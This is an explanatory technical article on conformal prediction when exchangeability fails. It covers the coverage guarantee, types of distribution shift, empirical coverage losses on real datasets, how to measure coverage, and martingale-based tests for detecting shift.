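# Conformal prediction under distribution shift and violated exchangeability

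## What conformal prediction guarantees, and how a shift breaks it

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing the uncertainty of a predictive model. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one, such as several possible diagnoses for a scan or a range of prices for a house. The user picks an error rate α, and the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α for any model, however badly it fits. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. Its one substantial assumption is that the labelled examples used to set the size of the sets and the new cases that come later are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck, even though each card dealt changes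 the odds for the next.

Real deployments often violate exchangeability. For example, a hospital may begin to admit older patients, a disease may spread, or a lender's customers may run into a recession. Once the new cases differ from the old ones, a prediction set with a 90% guarantee may contain the true outcome much less than 90% of the time, and the model's output may not show that this has happened.

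### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Most practical work uses split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and calibration. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a procedure that can be summarized in four steps.

1. Fit a model on one body of data.
2. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that measures how badly a candidate answer y fits the model's output for an input x. Larger is worse. For a numerical answer the usual choice is the distance between y and the model's prediction; for a class, it can be minus the probability that the model gives to that class.
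3. Take a calibration set of n labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute the score of the true answer for each.
4. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, put into the prediction set every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the scores are errors in house prices and the 90th smallest is £20,000, every new house gets the interval "prediction plus or minus £20,000". With only 8 examples, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the threshold is infinite by convention. The prediction set then contains every possible answer, which satisfies the coverage guarantee but makes the set useless.

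### Why the sets cover the truth

For the proof, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the true answer for the new case. The prediction set contains the truth exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the threshold. Suppose for simplicity that no two scores are equal.

- Sₙ₊₁ is at or below the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. This is true of any n + 1 distinct numbers.
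- If the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
- So the probability of coverage is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Equal scores can only raise the coverage. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) prove essentially this as the first lemma in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. The argument needs exchangeability only for the second point, the uniform rank. If new cases tend to have larger scores than the calibration examples, the new score ranks high too often, and k/(n + 1) is the wrong probability.

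The training data matter little to this argument. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the calibration examples and the new case only need to be exchangeable given the training data. A model trained on ten-year-old records may predict poorly today, and its prediction sets will then be large, but they keep their coverage guarantee if the calibration set is current. A difference between the calibration data and the deployment data is what puts coverage at risk.

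### One threshold or the average over many

The probability in the proof is the marginal coverage, which averages over the random draws of both the new case and the calibration set. A user, however, has only one calibration set and may apply the threshold computed from it to a million cases. The coverage of that threshold, given the calibration set, is the training-conditional coverage, and it can be lower than 1 − α.

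When the draws are independent and from one distribution, with no equal scores, the training-conditional coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the mean is 90% and the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so roughly one calibration set in six yields a threshold that covers less than 87% of future cases. With n = 999, the standard deviation is just under 1 point. The marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail to find how often a calibration set gives low coverage. A user can make low coverage less likely by running the same procedure at a slightly stricter level, with an adjustment that shrinks like 1/√n. This finer guarantee needs independence, not just exchangeability, because exchangeable calibration scores could all be unusually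 high or low together.

### The kinds of shift

Let P be the joint distribution of inputs and answers in the calibration data, and Q their joint distribution in deployment. P and Q can differ in several ways, and the right remedy depends on how they differ.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs but not the distribution of the answer given the input. For example, an insurer that expands from cities to the countryside insures more old cars and more drivers with long commutes, but a given driver in a given car is as likely to crash as before.

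Under label shift, the class proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia detector built in August from X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients, because pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. Label shift suits problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift suits those in which the input causes the label. Treating the January data as covariate shift would be a mistake, since a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than outside one.

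Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of the answer given the input. After interest rates rise, for example, a lender may see more defaults among applicants with the same incomes and debts as before. Label shift usually changes this distribution too, but that change can be calculated from the new class proportions, while there is no such formula for conditional shift in general.

Two further violations involve the order of the examples. In drift over time, each example comes from a slightly different distribution than the last, so there is no single P. Electricity use is typical, and *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) takes it as a test case. Dependence between examples can break exchangeability even when they all have the same distribution. Hot days tend to follow hot days, so yesterday's temperature is more useful for predicting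 today's than a reading from last spring, and a shuffled record would look different from the real one.

### A two-group example

A small example shows how far a shift can lower coverage. Suppose each case belongs to one of two groups, and the input reveals which. The scores of true answers are uniform on [0, 1] for routine cases and uniform on [0, 2] for hard ones. Hard cases make up 10% of the calibration data and 50% of the cases in deployment. Nothing changes within each group, so this is a covariate shift. (If the groups were two classes of answer instead, the same numbers would describe a label shift.) The target coverage is 90% (α = 0.1).

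With a large calibration set, the threshold t is the point below which 90% of calibration scores fall. For t up to 1, a share t of routine scores and a share t/2 of hard scores lie below it, so

0.9 × t + 0.1 × t/2 = 0.95t = 0.9, which gives t = 0.947.

In deployment the same threshold covers

0.5 × 0.947 + 0.5 × 0.947/2 = 0.75 × 0.947 = 0.71.

Coverage is 71%, which is 19 percentage points below the 90% target. This shortfall is called the coverage gap. The miss rate has nearly tripled, from 10% to 29%.

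More calibration data from P would not help, because the threshold would only vary less around the same wrong value. With 99 calibration examples, deployment coverage varies around 71% with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. With 999, the standard deviation falls below one point, but coverage still centres on 71%.

Even before the shift, the threshold of 0.947 covers 94.7% of routine cases but only 47.4% of hard ones. Average coverage is 90% because hard cases are rare, so it falls when they become more common. Separate thresholds of 0.9 for routine cases and 1.8 for hard ones would give 90% coverage in each group, and therefore under any mix of the two. More generally, Angelopoulos and colleagues state that coverage at every value of the input implies coverage under every covariate shift. They also show that, for continuous inputs, no method can guarantee such coverage with sets of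 useful size without further assumptions. Coverage within each group is easy to achieve when there are only a few known groups, each with plenty of calibration data.

One measure of how far Q is from P is the likelihood ratio, w = dQ/dP, which is how many times as likely a point is in deployment as in calibration. Here it is 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a routine case and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a hard one. The ratio depends only on the input under covariate shift and only on the class under label shift, which makes it possible to estimate. Tibshirani and colleagues use it to weight the calibration scores, under a relaxed condition they call weighted exchangeability.

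The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. For the groups it is 0.4, from the event "the case is hard", which has probability 0.1 under P and 0.5 under Q. For the scores it is 0.2, because the event "the score is above 1" has probability 0.05 in calibration and 0.25 in deployment, and no other event about the score differs by more. Coverage is an event about the score, so the distance between score distributions is more relevant, and Barber and colleagues use it in the sharper of their bounds on the coverage gap. A shift in features that the model ignores may leave the scores, and so the coverage, unchanged.

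Coverage can also rise. If deployment brought no hard cases, the threshold of 0.947 would cover 94.7%. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, study this situation with more than two groups. They find that coverage is too low when the deployment mix leans towards groups with high scores and too high when it leans towards groups with low scores. Excess coverage is a milder fault, but it means the sets are larger than necessary.

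### What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

Inputs are usually available immediately, while true answers arrive late, cost money to obtain, or never arrive. In the two-group example, inputs are enough to detect the shift, because counting the groups shows that hard cases have risen from 10% to 50%. If instead the mix stays at 10% hard cases but the answers to routine cases become less predictable, their scores may also become uniform on [0, 2], like those of hard cases. The threshold of 0.947 then covers only 47% of cases, far fewer than before, and monitoring the inputs would not reveal the problem because their distribution has not changed.

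Monitoring the inputs cannot catch a change that affects only the answer given the input. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, distinguish this from a change in the inputs alone and a change in both, and note that only the last two can be detected without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports testing this limit in two application domains. When only the answer given the input changed, all of its label-free indicators moved by exactly zero. Drift over time likewise has a part that changes the inputs and a part that cannot be detected until labels arrive.

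Label shift can be detected from unlabelled data under certain conditions. Lipton and colleagues prove that the class proportions have changed exactly when the frequencies of the predicted classes have, provided that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, every class in deployment also occurs in the calibration data, and the classifier's confusion matrix (the table of predicted against true classes) is invertible. Unlabelled data cannot confirm the first of these conditions.

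A visible change in the inputs also doesn't reveal which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose that 10% of patients in the calibration data are ill, that 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy cough, and that coughing then rises from 26% of patients to 50%. If this is label shift, so that the ill and the healthy each cough at the same rate as before, 50% of patients are now ill. If it is covariate shift, so that patients with and without a cough are each as likely to be ill as before, about 17% are. The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove more generally that the same inputs can be consistent with either shift, that a classifier's error differs between the two, and that a method that estimates the error correctly under one gets it wrong under the other.

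As a result, prediction sets may need to be larger. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, require a target coverage, such as 90%, within every class separately. They construct two deployment distributions with the same distribution of inputs but different correct thresholds. A method without deployment labels cannot tell them apart, however many inputs it sees, so if it covers every class under both, its sets must be larger than necessary under one of them. Label-free corrections remain possible when an assumption such as covariate shift or label shift links P to Q. That link has to come from knowledge of how the cases arise, and the available corrections differ mainly in how much of this knowledge they require.

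| What the user knows about the shift | Data at hand besides the calibration set | Correction that applies |
|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs change, by a known likelihood ratio | None | Weight the calibration scores by the ratio |
| Only the inputs change, by an unknown ratio | Unlabelled deployment inputs | Estimate the ratio, then weight |
| Only the class proportions change | Unlabelled deployment inputs, or the new proportions | Weight by class |
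| Q lies within a stated distance of P | None | Raise the threshold to cover the worst case |
| Nothing | Fresh labels from deployment | Recalibrate on the new labels |
| Data drift or depend on one another over time | Answers that arrive after each prediction | Favour recent scores, or adjust the threshold as errors occur |

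## How far coverage falls on real data

In the two-group example, coverage fell from 90% to 71%. On real data, the drop ranges from zero to almost all of the coverage, sometimes among models that share the same records and months of deployment. Each measurement below was made by applying a threshold from the old data to the new data without correction.

### The size of the drop

The widest range of results comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) used SALT, a collection of supply-chain records, for eight tasks that each predict one field of a sales order, such as its payment terms. Lee trained gradient-boosted decision trees on records from before February 2020, calibrated on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested on later ones. The nonconformity score, from adaptive prediction sets (APS), adds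 up the predicted probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one. The target coverage was 90%.

| Field to predict (number of classes) | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group (459) | 83.6% | 12.4% | +1.0 |
| Payment terms (137) | 90.8% | 13.7% | +4.0 |
| Shipping condition (45) | 93.5% | 21.8% | +11.9 |
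| Shipping point (69) | 91.2% | 72.7% | +13.1 |
| Plant (35) | 92.0% | 81.4% | −8.7 |
| Delivery terms, per item (13) | 95.0% | 83.7% | +63.4 |
| Delivery terms, per order (13) | 95.5% | 87.0% | +7.6 |
| Sales office (25) | 99.9% | 99.9% | −0.2 |

The coverage figures are averages over 50 training runs. Coverage collapsed for three fields, fell by 8.5 to 18.5 points for four, and held for one. Every calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so chance variation in the calibration data cannot explain the losses. The passage of a few months cannot explain them either, because no task lost more than 2 points in a control that Lee ran entirely on data from 2018 and 2019.

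Coverage usually falls less on images. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) audited CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three models that match pictures to text, so they can sort pictures into any list of named classes. They calibrated on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested on four variants: V2 (new photographs gathered in the same way), Sketch (drawings), R (renditions such as paintings and toys) and A (photographs chosen because an earlier classifier got them wrong). The table gives coverage with the APS score at a 90% target, with the average number of classes per set in brackets where the paper reports it.

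| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, no shift | 90% (11.5) | 90% (5.5) | 90% (5.0) |
| V2 | 88.8% (15.8) | 87.1% (7.4) | 87.7% (7.2) |
| Sketch | 86.1% (26.7) | 86.0% (14.1) | 86.4% (9.3) |
| R (200 classes only) | 90.1% (5.9) | 87.5% (2.7) | 90.5% (2.7) |
| A (200 classes only) | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

No model is the most robust throughout. OpenCLIP does worst on A by a wide margin but is level with the others on Sketch.

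*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven datasets with numerical answers and a 95% coverage target. Split conformal prediction around a boosted-tree model covered 96% of cases without a shift, 89% under a soft shift and 48% under a hard shift. In a soft shift, the deployment data was skewed towards one end of a variable such as air temperature but still overlapped the old data. On five of the datasets, a hard shift meant extrapolation, for example to concrete older than any specimen in the training data. On the other two, the inputs overlapped but their relation to the answer changed, as when a jet engine develops an unfamiliar fault. Across the eleven methods that always return a finite interval, coverage averaged 46% under extrapolation and 81% under the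 changed relation, but two datasets are too few to be good evidence that this second kind of shift, called conditional shift, is milder in general.

Results also vary on WILDS, a collection of datasets with naturally occurring shifts. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports a coverage loss of roughly 10% on iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs from camera traps. In small checks on two WILDS text datasets, Lee found that coverage changed by less than one point.

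Coverage also varies widely for language models. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 older open models, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. It calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, with a coverage target of 90%. Every model had coverage well below 90% on some pairs, and several had median coverage below 90%.

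### Only crossings of the threshold count

Coverage in deployment is the share of deployment scores at or below the threshold. The coverage gap is therefore the difference between the cumulative distributions of the calibration and deployment scores at that threshold. The size of a shift in the inputs doesn't determine how many scores cross the threshold, since a large shift can move none across and a small one can move many.

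Lee applied three standard shift detectors to the pandemic data: maximum mean discrepancy (a distance between two samples), a classifier trained to tell old records from new, and the population stability index (a monitoring measure from credit scoring). All three flagged all eight tasks, including the one that lost no coverage. The rank correlation between their readings and the loss of coverage was at most 0.19. A detector can justify a closer look, but its reading is of little use for estimating how much coverage has been lost.

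A large shift in the scores may not reduce coverage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest vertical distance between two cumulative distributions. In the training run that Lee examined, it was 0.994 for the sales-office task, so nearly every score had changed. Coverage stayed at 99.9% because the scores moved without crossing the threshold.

The loss in coverage also depends on the model. When Lee replaced LightGBM with CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, the loss on the shipping condition fell from 72 points to 1, while the loss on the shipping point rose from 18.5 points to 62. The CatBoost figures come from a single training run, and results for the shipping point varied widely between runs, but the contrast is too large to ignore. So one model's coverage is weak evidence of another's, even on the same data.

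Lee attributes the loss of coverage to some models' heavy reliance on one feature whose values change. The models for sales group and shipping condition relied mainly on the sales document number, and only about 2% of its values occurred in both the training and the test period. The sales-office model relied on the sales organization, for which the overlap was 61%. Across 16 tasks from nine fields of application, the top feature's share of the model's total feature importance had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. A user can compute this share before deployment, and Lee uses 40% as a warning level, but chose that level after seeing eight of the tasks. The correlation was also weak for random forests (0.30) and neural networks (0.43).

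### Sets that grow when the model is unsure

Some nonconformity scores limit the loss of coverage by producing larger sets for harder inputs. The simplest score for classification, known as LAC, is one minus the predicted probability. If its threshold is 0.8, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. Suppose a drawing is hard to classify, and the model's six largest probabilities are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. LAC includes only two classes, while APS with a threshold of 0.9 includes at least six, because those six probabilities add up to only 0.85.

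This is largely why APS has higher coverage on shifted images. Averaged over the three models and four ImageNet variants, Sharma and Dutta measured 70% coverage for LAC with 2.0 classes per set, and 84% for APS with 9.6. A third score, RAPS, penalizes unlikely classes to keep the sets small, and reached 82% with 4.3 classes. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024) had also found, in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, that APS kept or nearly kept its average coverage on the ImageNet variants by enlarging its sets, while LAC and RAPS fell short. In the 2026 audit, however, APS covered only 65% of the images in ImageNet-A with OpenCLIP.

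Regression methods differ in the same way. A Gaussian process, a model whose stated uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, gives wider intervals as it extrapolates. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, its conformal version covered 75% under hard shift, against 48% for the boosted trees, but its intervals spanned on average 67% of the target variable's range, against 22% for the trees. Decision trees cannot widen their intervals because they give every input beyond the training range the same prediction as at the edge. In a dataset of buildings, for example, heating load rises with the area of glass. Tree-based methods trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing still predicted about 22.8 kWh per square metre at 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4. Split conformal intervals covered 3% of these buildings.

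Adaptive scores help only if the model becomes less confident as its errors increase. In Lee's three collapsed tasks, the model became more confident, and the prediction sets shrank while coverage fell. Users can monitor set sizes without waiting for labels. But coverage also fell on Sketch, where the sets grew, so neither a decrease nor an increase in set size is reassuring by itself.

### What an average hides

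Overall coverage on Sketch was 86%, but for each of the three models the worst class had coverage of about zero, and between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%.

Some of this spread would occur by chance, since each class has only about 50 drawings. If every class had a true coverage of exactly 90%, about 38% of classes would still measure below 90%, which is close to the observed 41–44%. Under the same assumption, only about two classes in 100,000 would measure below 70%, but Sharma and Dutta found more than 100 in 1,000. Part of the problem exists even without the shift, since the worst class on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a coverage of only about 20% with a single threshold.

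In the two-group example, separate thresholds for routine and hard cases solved this problem because scores within each group did not change. On Sketch, scores within each class do change, and the thresholds that suit each class on photographs have a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20 with those that suit it on drawings. When Sharma and Dutta calibrated CLIP separately for each class on photographs, the average set grew from 27 to 45 classes and coverage of the worst class stayed at zero. Raising the overall target to 99.9% brought coverage of CLIP's worst class only to 31%, with an average of 453 classes in each set.

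The failing classes are also hard to identify in advance. Accuracy, confidence and coverage for a class on the original photographs are poor predictors of its coverage on Sketch, with correlations of 0.06 to 0.19. The model's accuracy for the class on Sketch is a better predictor, with a rank correlation of about 0.7.

In the engineering data, too, the misses were concentrated. Under soft shift, split conformal prediction covered 89% on average but 79% in the worst group of each dataset. Where the groups were bands of the shifting variable, the band furthest from the old data had the lowest coverage. The average therefore overstates coverage for users who need the intervals mainly for unusual cases.

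### Why lost accuracy is only a partial guide

Models with larger errors usually have lower coverage. Across 77 combinations of method and dataset, Lawal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the growth in prediction error and the loss of coverage under hard shift. But coverage depends on how large the errors are relative to the width of the intervals. The boosted trees with split conformal intervals had the smallest errors of all methods, at 18% of the target's range, but their intervals covered only 48% of the true values. An ensemble of neural networks without conformal calibration had errors twice as large but covered 60%, because its intervals were nearly twice as wide.

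A more accurate model does not necessarily lose less coverage. Larger versions of CLIP raised accuracy on Sketch from 48% to 61%, yet average coverage stayed between 85% and 87% for every size of all three models. Calibration sets each model's coverage at 90% on the original photographs, whatever its accuracy. Higher accuracy instead makes the prediction sets smaller, and CLIP's fell from 27 classes to 15.

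On the shipping-condition task, coverage fell by 72 points even though accuracy rose by 12. Lee attributes the collapse to confident mistakes, but the form of APS that Lee used may also have contributed. It includes a class's full probability in that class's score, so if the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives its top class a probability of 0.98, that class scores 0.98 and is left out. The set is then empty even if the model is right. A model that grows more confident after calibration could lose coverage in this way without making more mistakes. The share of empty sets would show how much of the loss has this cause. Many implementations avoid the problem by always including the top class, which keeps coverage from falling below accuracy.

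### How to measure coverage under shift

Measuring coverage directly requires true answers from deployment, but often not many. The following procedure applies to any of the methods in later sections.

1. **Sample at random from deployment.** Labels that arrive early may not be typical. Loans that default within a month, for example, differ from those that default after two years.

2. **Report the estimate with its error.** If a share c of m independent cases is covered, the standard error is √(c(1 − c)/m). At 90% coverage, 100 labels give a 95% interval of about ±6 percentage points and 1,000 labels give ±2. A loss of 19 points is obvious with 100 labels, while a loss of 3 needs at least 500. For small samples, or coverage near 0% or 100%, an exact binomial interval is better.

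3. **Allow for the calibration draw.** With 999 calibration examples and 1,000 test labels, the calibration draw and the test sample each contribute a standard deviation of just under 1 point, and together they come to about 1.3. A measured coverage of 88% is then compatible with no shift at all.

4. **Repeat the measurement on held-out old data.** This gives a baseline and may reveal trouble early. Lee's sales-group task had only 83.6% coverage before the test period began. Lee attributes this to the 459 classes, but the conformal guarantee doesn't depend on the number of classes. Lee calibrated on the first half of the February–July records and checked on the second, so the data were probably drifting already.

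5. **Report groups as well as the average.** The groups should be fixed in advance and large enough to measure. The lowest of many noisy figures is low by chance, and a simulation shows by how much. With 1,000 classes, 50 cases in each and a true coverage of 90% everywhere, the worst class would typically measure about 74%. Lawal and colleagues accepted groups with as few as 15 cases, where a single miss costs almost 7 points, so some of their worst-group figures may be too pessimistic.

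6. **Put set size beside coverage.** An average size or width should come with the share of sets that are empty and the share that contain every answer. In Lee's experiments, RAPS cut the sales-group loss from 74 points to 10, but its sets contained 232 of the 459 classes on average.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, studied a conformal method that removes doubtful claims from a language model's answer so that all remaining claims are true with a chosen probability. They found that this guarantee fails when the calibration questions differ from the questions asked in use. The usual measure of success counts an answer with no claims left as correct, so they report the share of answers that keep at least one claim.

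The binomial formula assumes independent cases, but repeated measurements of one machine or patient are not independent. In the jet-engine data, each engine supplies many rows. Split conformal coverage on new engines was 90% when Lawal and colleagues split the rows at random, which put the same engines in both training and calibration, and 96% when they kept each engine's rows together. With the random split, the model had already trained on the calibration engines, so its errors on them were too small and the threshold was too low. Test rows from one engine are also dependent, so a user can estimate the error in measured coverage by resampling whole engines instead of rows.

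Coverage measured in one period may soon be out of date. For a roadside air-quality sensor calibrated before December, conformal intervals based on quantile regression covered 93–97% of held-out hours from the calibration period. Over the winter, from December to March, monthly coverage fell to 86–93%. Checks on the earlier months had shown no sign of this drop.

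## Testing whether new data are still exchangeable with the old

A deployed model needs repeated checks, but the binomial interval described earlier is suited only to a single check on a fixed number of labels. A user who recomputes it after every new label will eventually see it exclude 90% even if nothing has changed. Conformal test martingales can be checked after every label while still limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced them in 2003, according to *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012).

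### From scores to p-values

Suppose that labelled cases arrive one at a time after calibration. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be all the scores so far, beginning with the calibration scores and ending with that of the newest case. The conformal p-value of the newest case is

pₙ = (number of scores above Sₙ + θₙ × number of scores equal to Sₙ) / n,

where θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1, and Sₙ counts as equal to itself. A p-value of 0.03 means that only about 3% of the scores are worse. A case falls outside a 90% prediction set when its p-value is below about 0.1.

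If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. As in the coverage proof, the newest of the n scores is equally likely to have any rank, so pₙ is uniform. The same argument applies to the remaining n − 1 scores, whatever the value of pₙ, and repeating it back to the first score shows that the p-values are independent.

The random number θₙ breaks ties. Suppose a classifier gives 80% of cases the same lowest score. If ties counted in full, all these cases would have a p-value of 1. Someone who bet on large p-values would then profit even on exchangeable data, so a profit would no longer be evidence of a shift. Random tie-breaking spreads their p-values evenly between 0.2 and 1.

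### Betting against uniform p-values

Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes the test as a game. A gambler starts with wealth W₀ = 1. Before each case, the gambler chooses a betting function fₙ, which must be nonnegative with an area of 1 over [0, 1] and may depend on earlier p-values. The new p-value then changes the wealth to

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × fₙ(pₙ).

If pₙ is uniform, the expected factor is 1, so the game is fair and the wealth is a martingale. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1/δ. The expected wealth on stopping is at least 1/δ times the probability of getting there, and in a fair game it cannot exceed 1. If the data are exchangeable, an alarm set at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of going off, however long the monitoring lasts.

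The best betting function is the true density of the p-values after the shift, because it makes log wealth grow fastest on average. In the two-group example, the shift raises the share of scores above 1 from 5% to 25%. With a large calibration set, these scores have p-values below 0.05, so such p-values become 5 times as likely as before, and the rest 0.75/0.95 = 0.79 times. A bet that pays these factors gains on average

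0.25 × ln 5 + 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.95) = 0.225

in log wealth per point. Hundredfold wealth (ln 100 = 4.6) takes about 20 labelled points, though single streams vary widely. Three scores above 1 in a row would be enough, since 5³ = 125.

A real gambler does not know these factors. The power bet, f(p) = κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1, assumes only that small p-values have become more common. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and a p-value of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. The best κ for the two-group shift is 0.61, which gains 0.14 per point and needs about 33 points. To avoid choosing κ, the gambler can spread the starting wealth evenly over all its values:

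Wₙ = ∫₀¹ (κp₁^(κ−1) × … × κpₙ^(κ−1)) dκ.

An average of fair games is also a fair game, so Ville's inequality still holds. The values of κ that suit the shift come to contribute most of the average. On the USPS collection of 9,298 handwritten digits, this average reached 2 × 10¹⁰, which is strong evidence that the order of the digits matters. A version that can change κ along the way reached 5 × 10¹⁸, but only 0.014 after Vovk shuffled the digits.

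A shift does not always make small p-values more common. Vovk also describes a betting strategy that follows a histogram of past p-values and can gain from any stable departure from uniformity. On 740 records of absence from work, its wealth reached 100.5, but it detected the evidence only near the end of the data.

### Changes that come late

Betting loses money while the data remain exchangeable. The best bet for the two-group shift, for example, loses 0.144 in log wealth per point. If the shift comes after 1,000 points, the wealth has fallen to about e⁻¹⁴⁴ by then, and the gambler needs another 660 labelled points to reach a wealth of 100.

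Two standard procedures from quality control avoid most of this delay by measuring growth since some earlier time i:

- **CUSUM** (cumulative sum) uses the largest value of Wₙ/Wᵢ over all i < n.
- **Shiryaev–Roberts** uses the sum of Wₙ/Wᵢ over all i < n.

Each procedure raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a threshold c. For the two-group shift and the best bet, CUSUM with c = 10,000 takes about 41 labelled points after the change to raise an alarm, regardless of when the change occurs.

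The guarantee is weaker, however, because these procedures can be expected to raise a false alarm eventually. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the value of a portfolio that puts one unit of money into the game at every step. Under exchangeability its expected value after n steps is n, so the expected time to the first false alarm is at least the threshold c. CUSUM never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev–Roberts, so the same bound applies. If the user restarts either procedure after each alarm, the long-run frequency of false alarms is at most 1/c.

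A false alarm can come well before the mean time. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) simulated the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with c set to one million. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.1 million points, but a quarter of the runs raised one before 320,000.

Mixtures of bets bring back part of the delay. During a long quiet period, most of the wealth moves to the most cautious bets, and the ratio Wₙ/Wᵢ starts from that allocation. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the delay of a plain conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time of the change, and that the delay of the usual CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions can grow in proportion to √c. They start a new mixture at every step, which reduces the delay to about ln c divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence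 (the average log likelihood ratio under the new distribution). For late changes, no method can do better to first order. For the scores in the two-group example, the divergence is 0.225, which is also the gain of the best bet.

The gambler can also make fresh starts and keep the lifetime false-alarm guarantee by dividing the initial wealth among them. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the change time. In a simulated shift of a normal mean from 0 to 1.2, this method detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than the plain martingale.

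Without such a division, each fresh start adds another chance of a false alarm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a scan of this kind on classifiers that screen for unsafe content, so it reports a measured false-alarm rate rather than a proven bound.

### A pool that fills with new data

The proof that p-values are independent requires each new score to be added to the pool with which later scores are compared, so after a shift the pool fills with shifted scores. In the two-group example with 99 calibration examples, the share of the pool scoring above 1 rises from 5% to about 20% after 300 shifted cases. That is close to the 25% of new cases that score above 1, so a gambler who has not reached the threshold by then has little left to bet on and may never reach it.

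A fixed reference set prevents this, but it makes the p-values dependent, because an unusual reference set distorts all of them together. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) keeps the reference set fixed and adds a penalty for the error in estimating the old distribution from it. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead uses betting odds that account for the dependence between ranks. With n reference scores and no ties, there are n + 1 gaps into which a new score can fall. If j of the m earlier test scores fell into a given gap, the next one falls there with probability (j + 1)/(n + 1 + m). Bets at these odds are exactly fair, so Ville's inequality applies again.

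### Detection delays on wine data

In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk and colleagues measured detection delays on wines with known quality ratings. They trained models on 1,000 white wines, ran the martingale on 1,000 more, and then switched to red wines. Their betting strategy, the Simple Jumper, divides its wealth among a mild bet on small p-values, a mild bet on large ones and no bet. At every step, it redistributes 1% of that wealth equally among the three. The table gives the median number of red wines observed before an alarm, across 1,000 simulations.

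| Score | Wealth of 100 | CUSUM, c = 10⁴ | Shiryaev–Roberts, c = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed error, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Absolute error, neural network | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| Absolute error, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Absolute error, support vector regression | 720 | 721 | 562 |
| Distance of the input from the training data | 29 | 29 | 27 |

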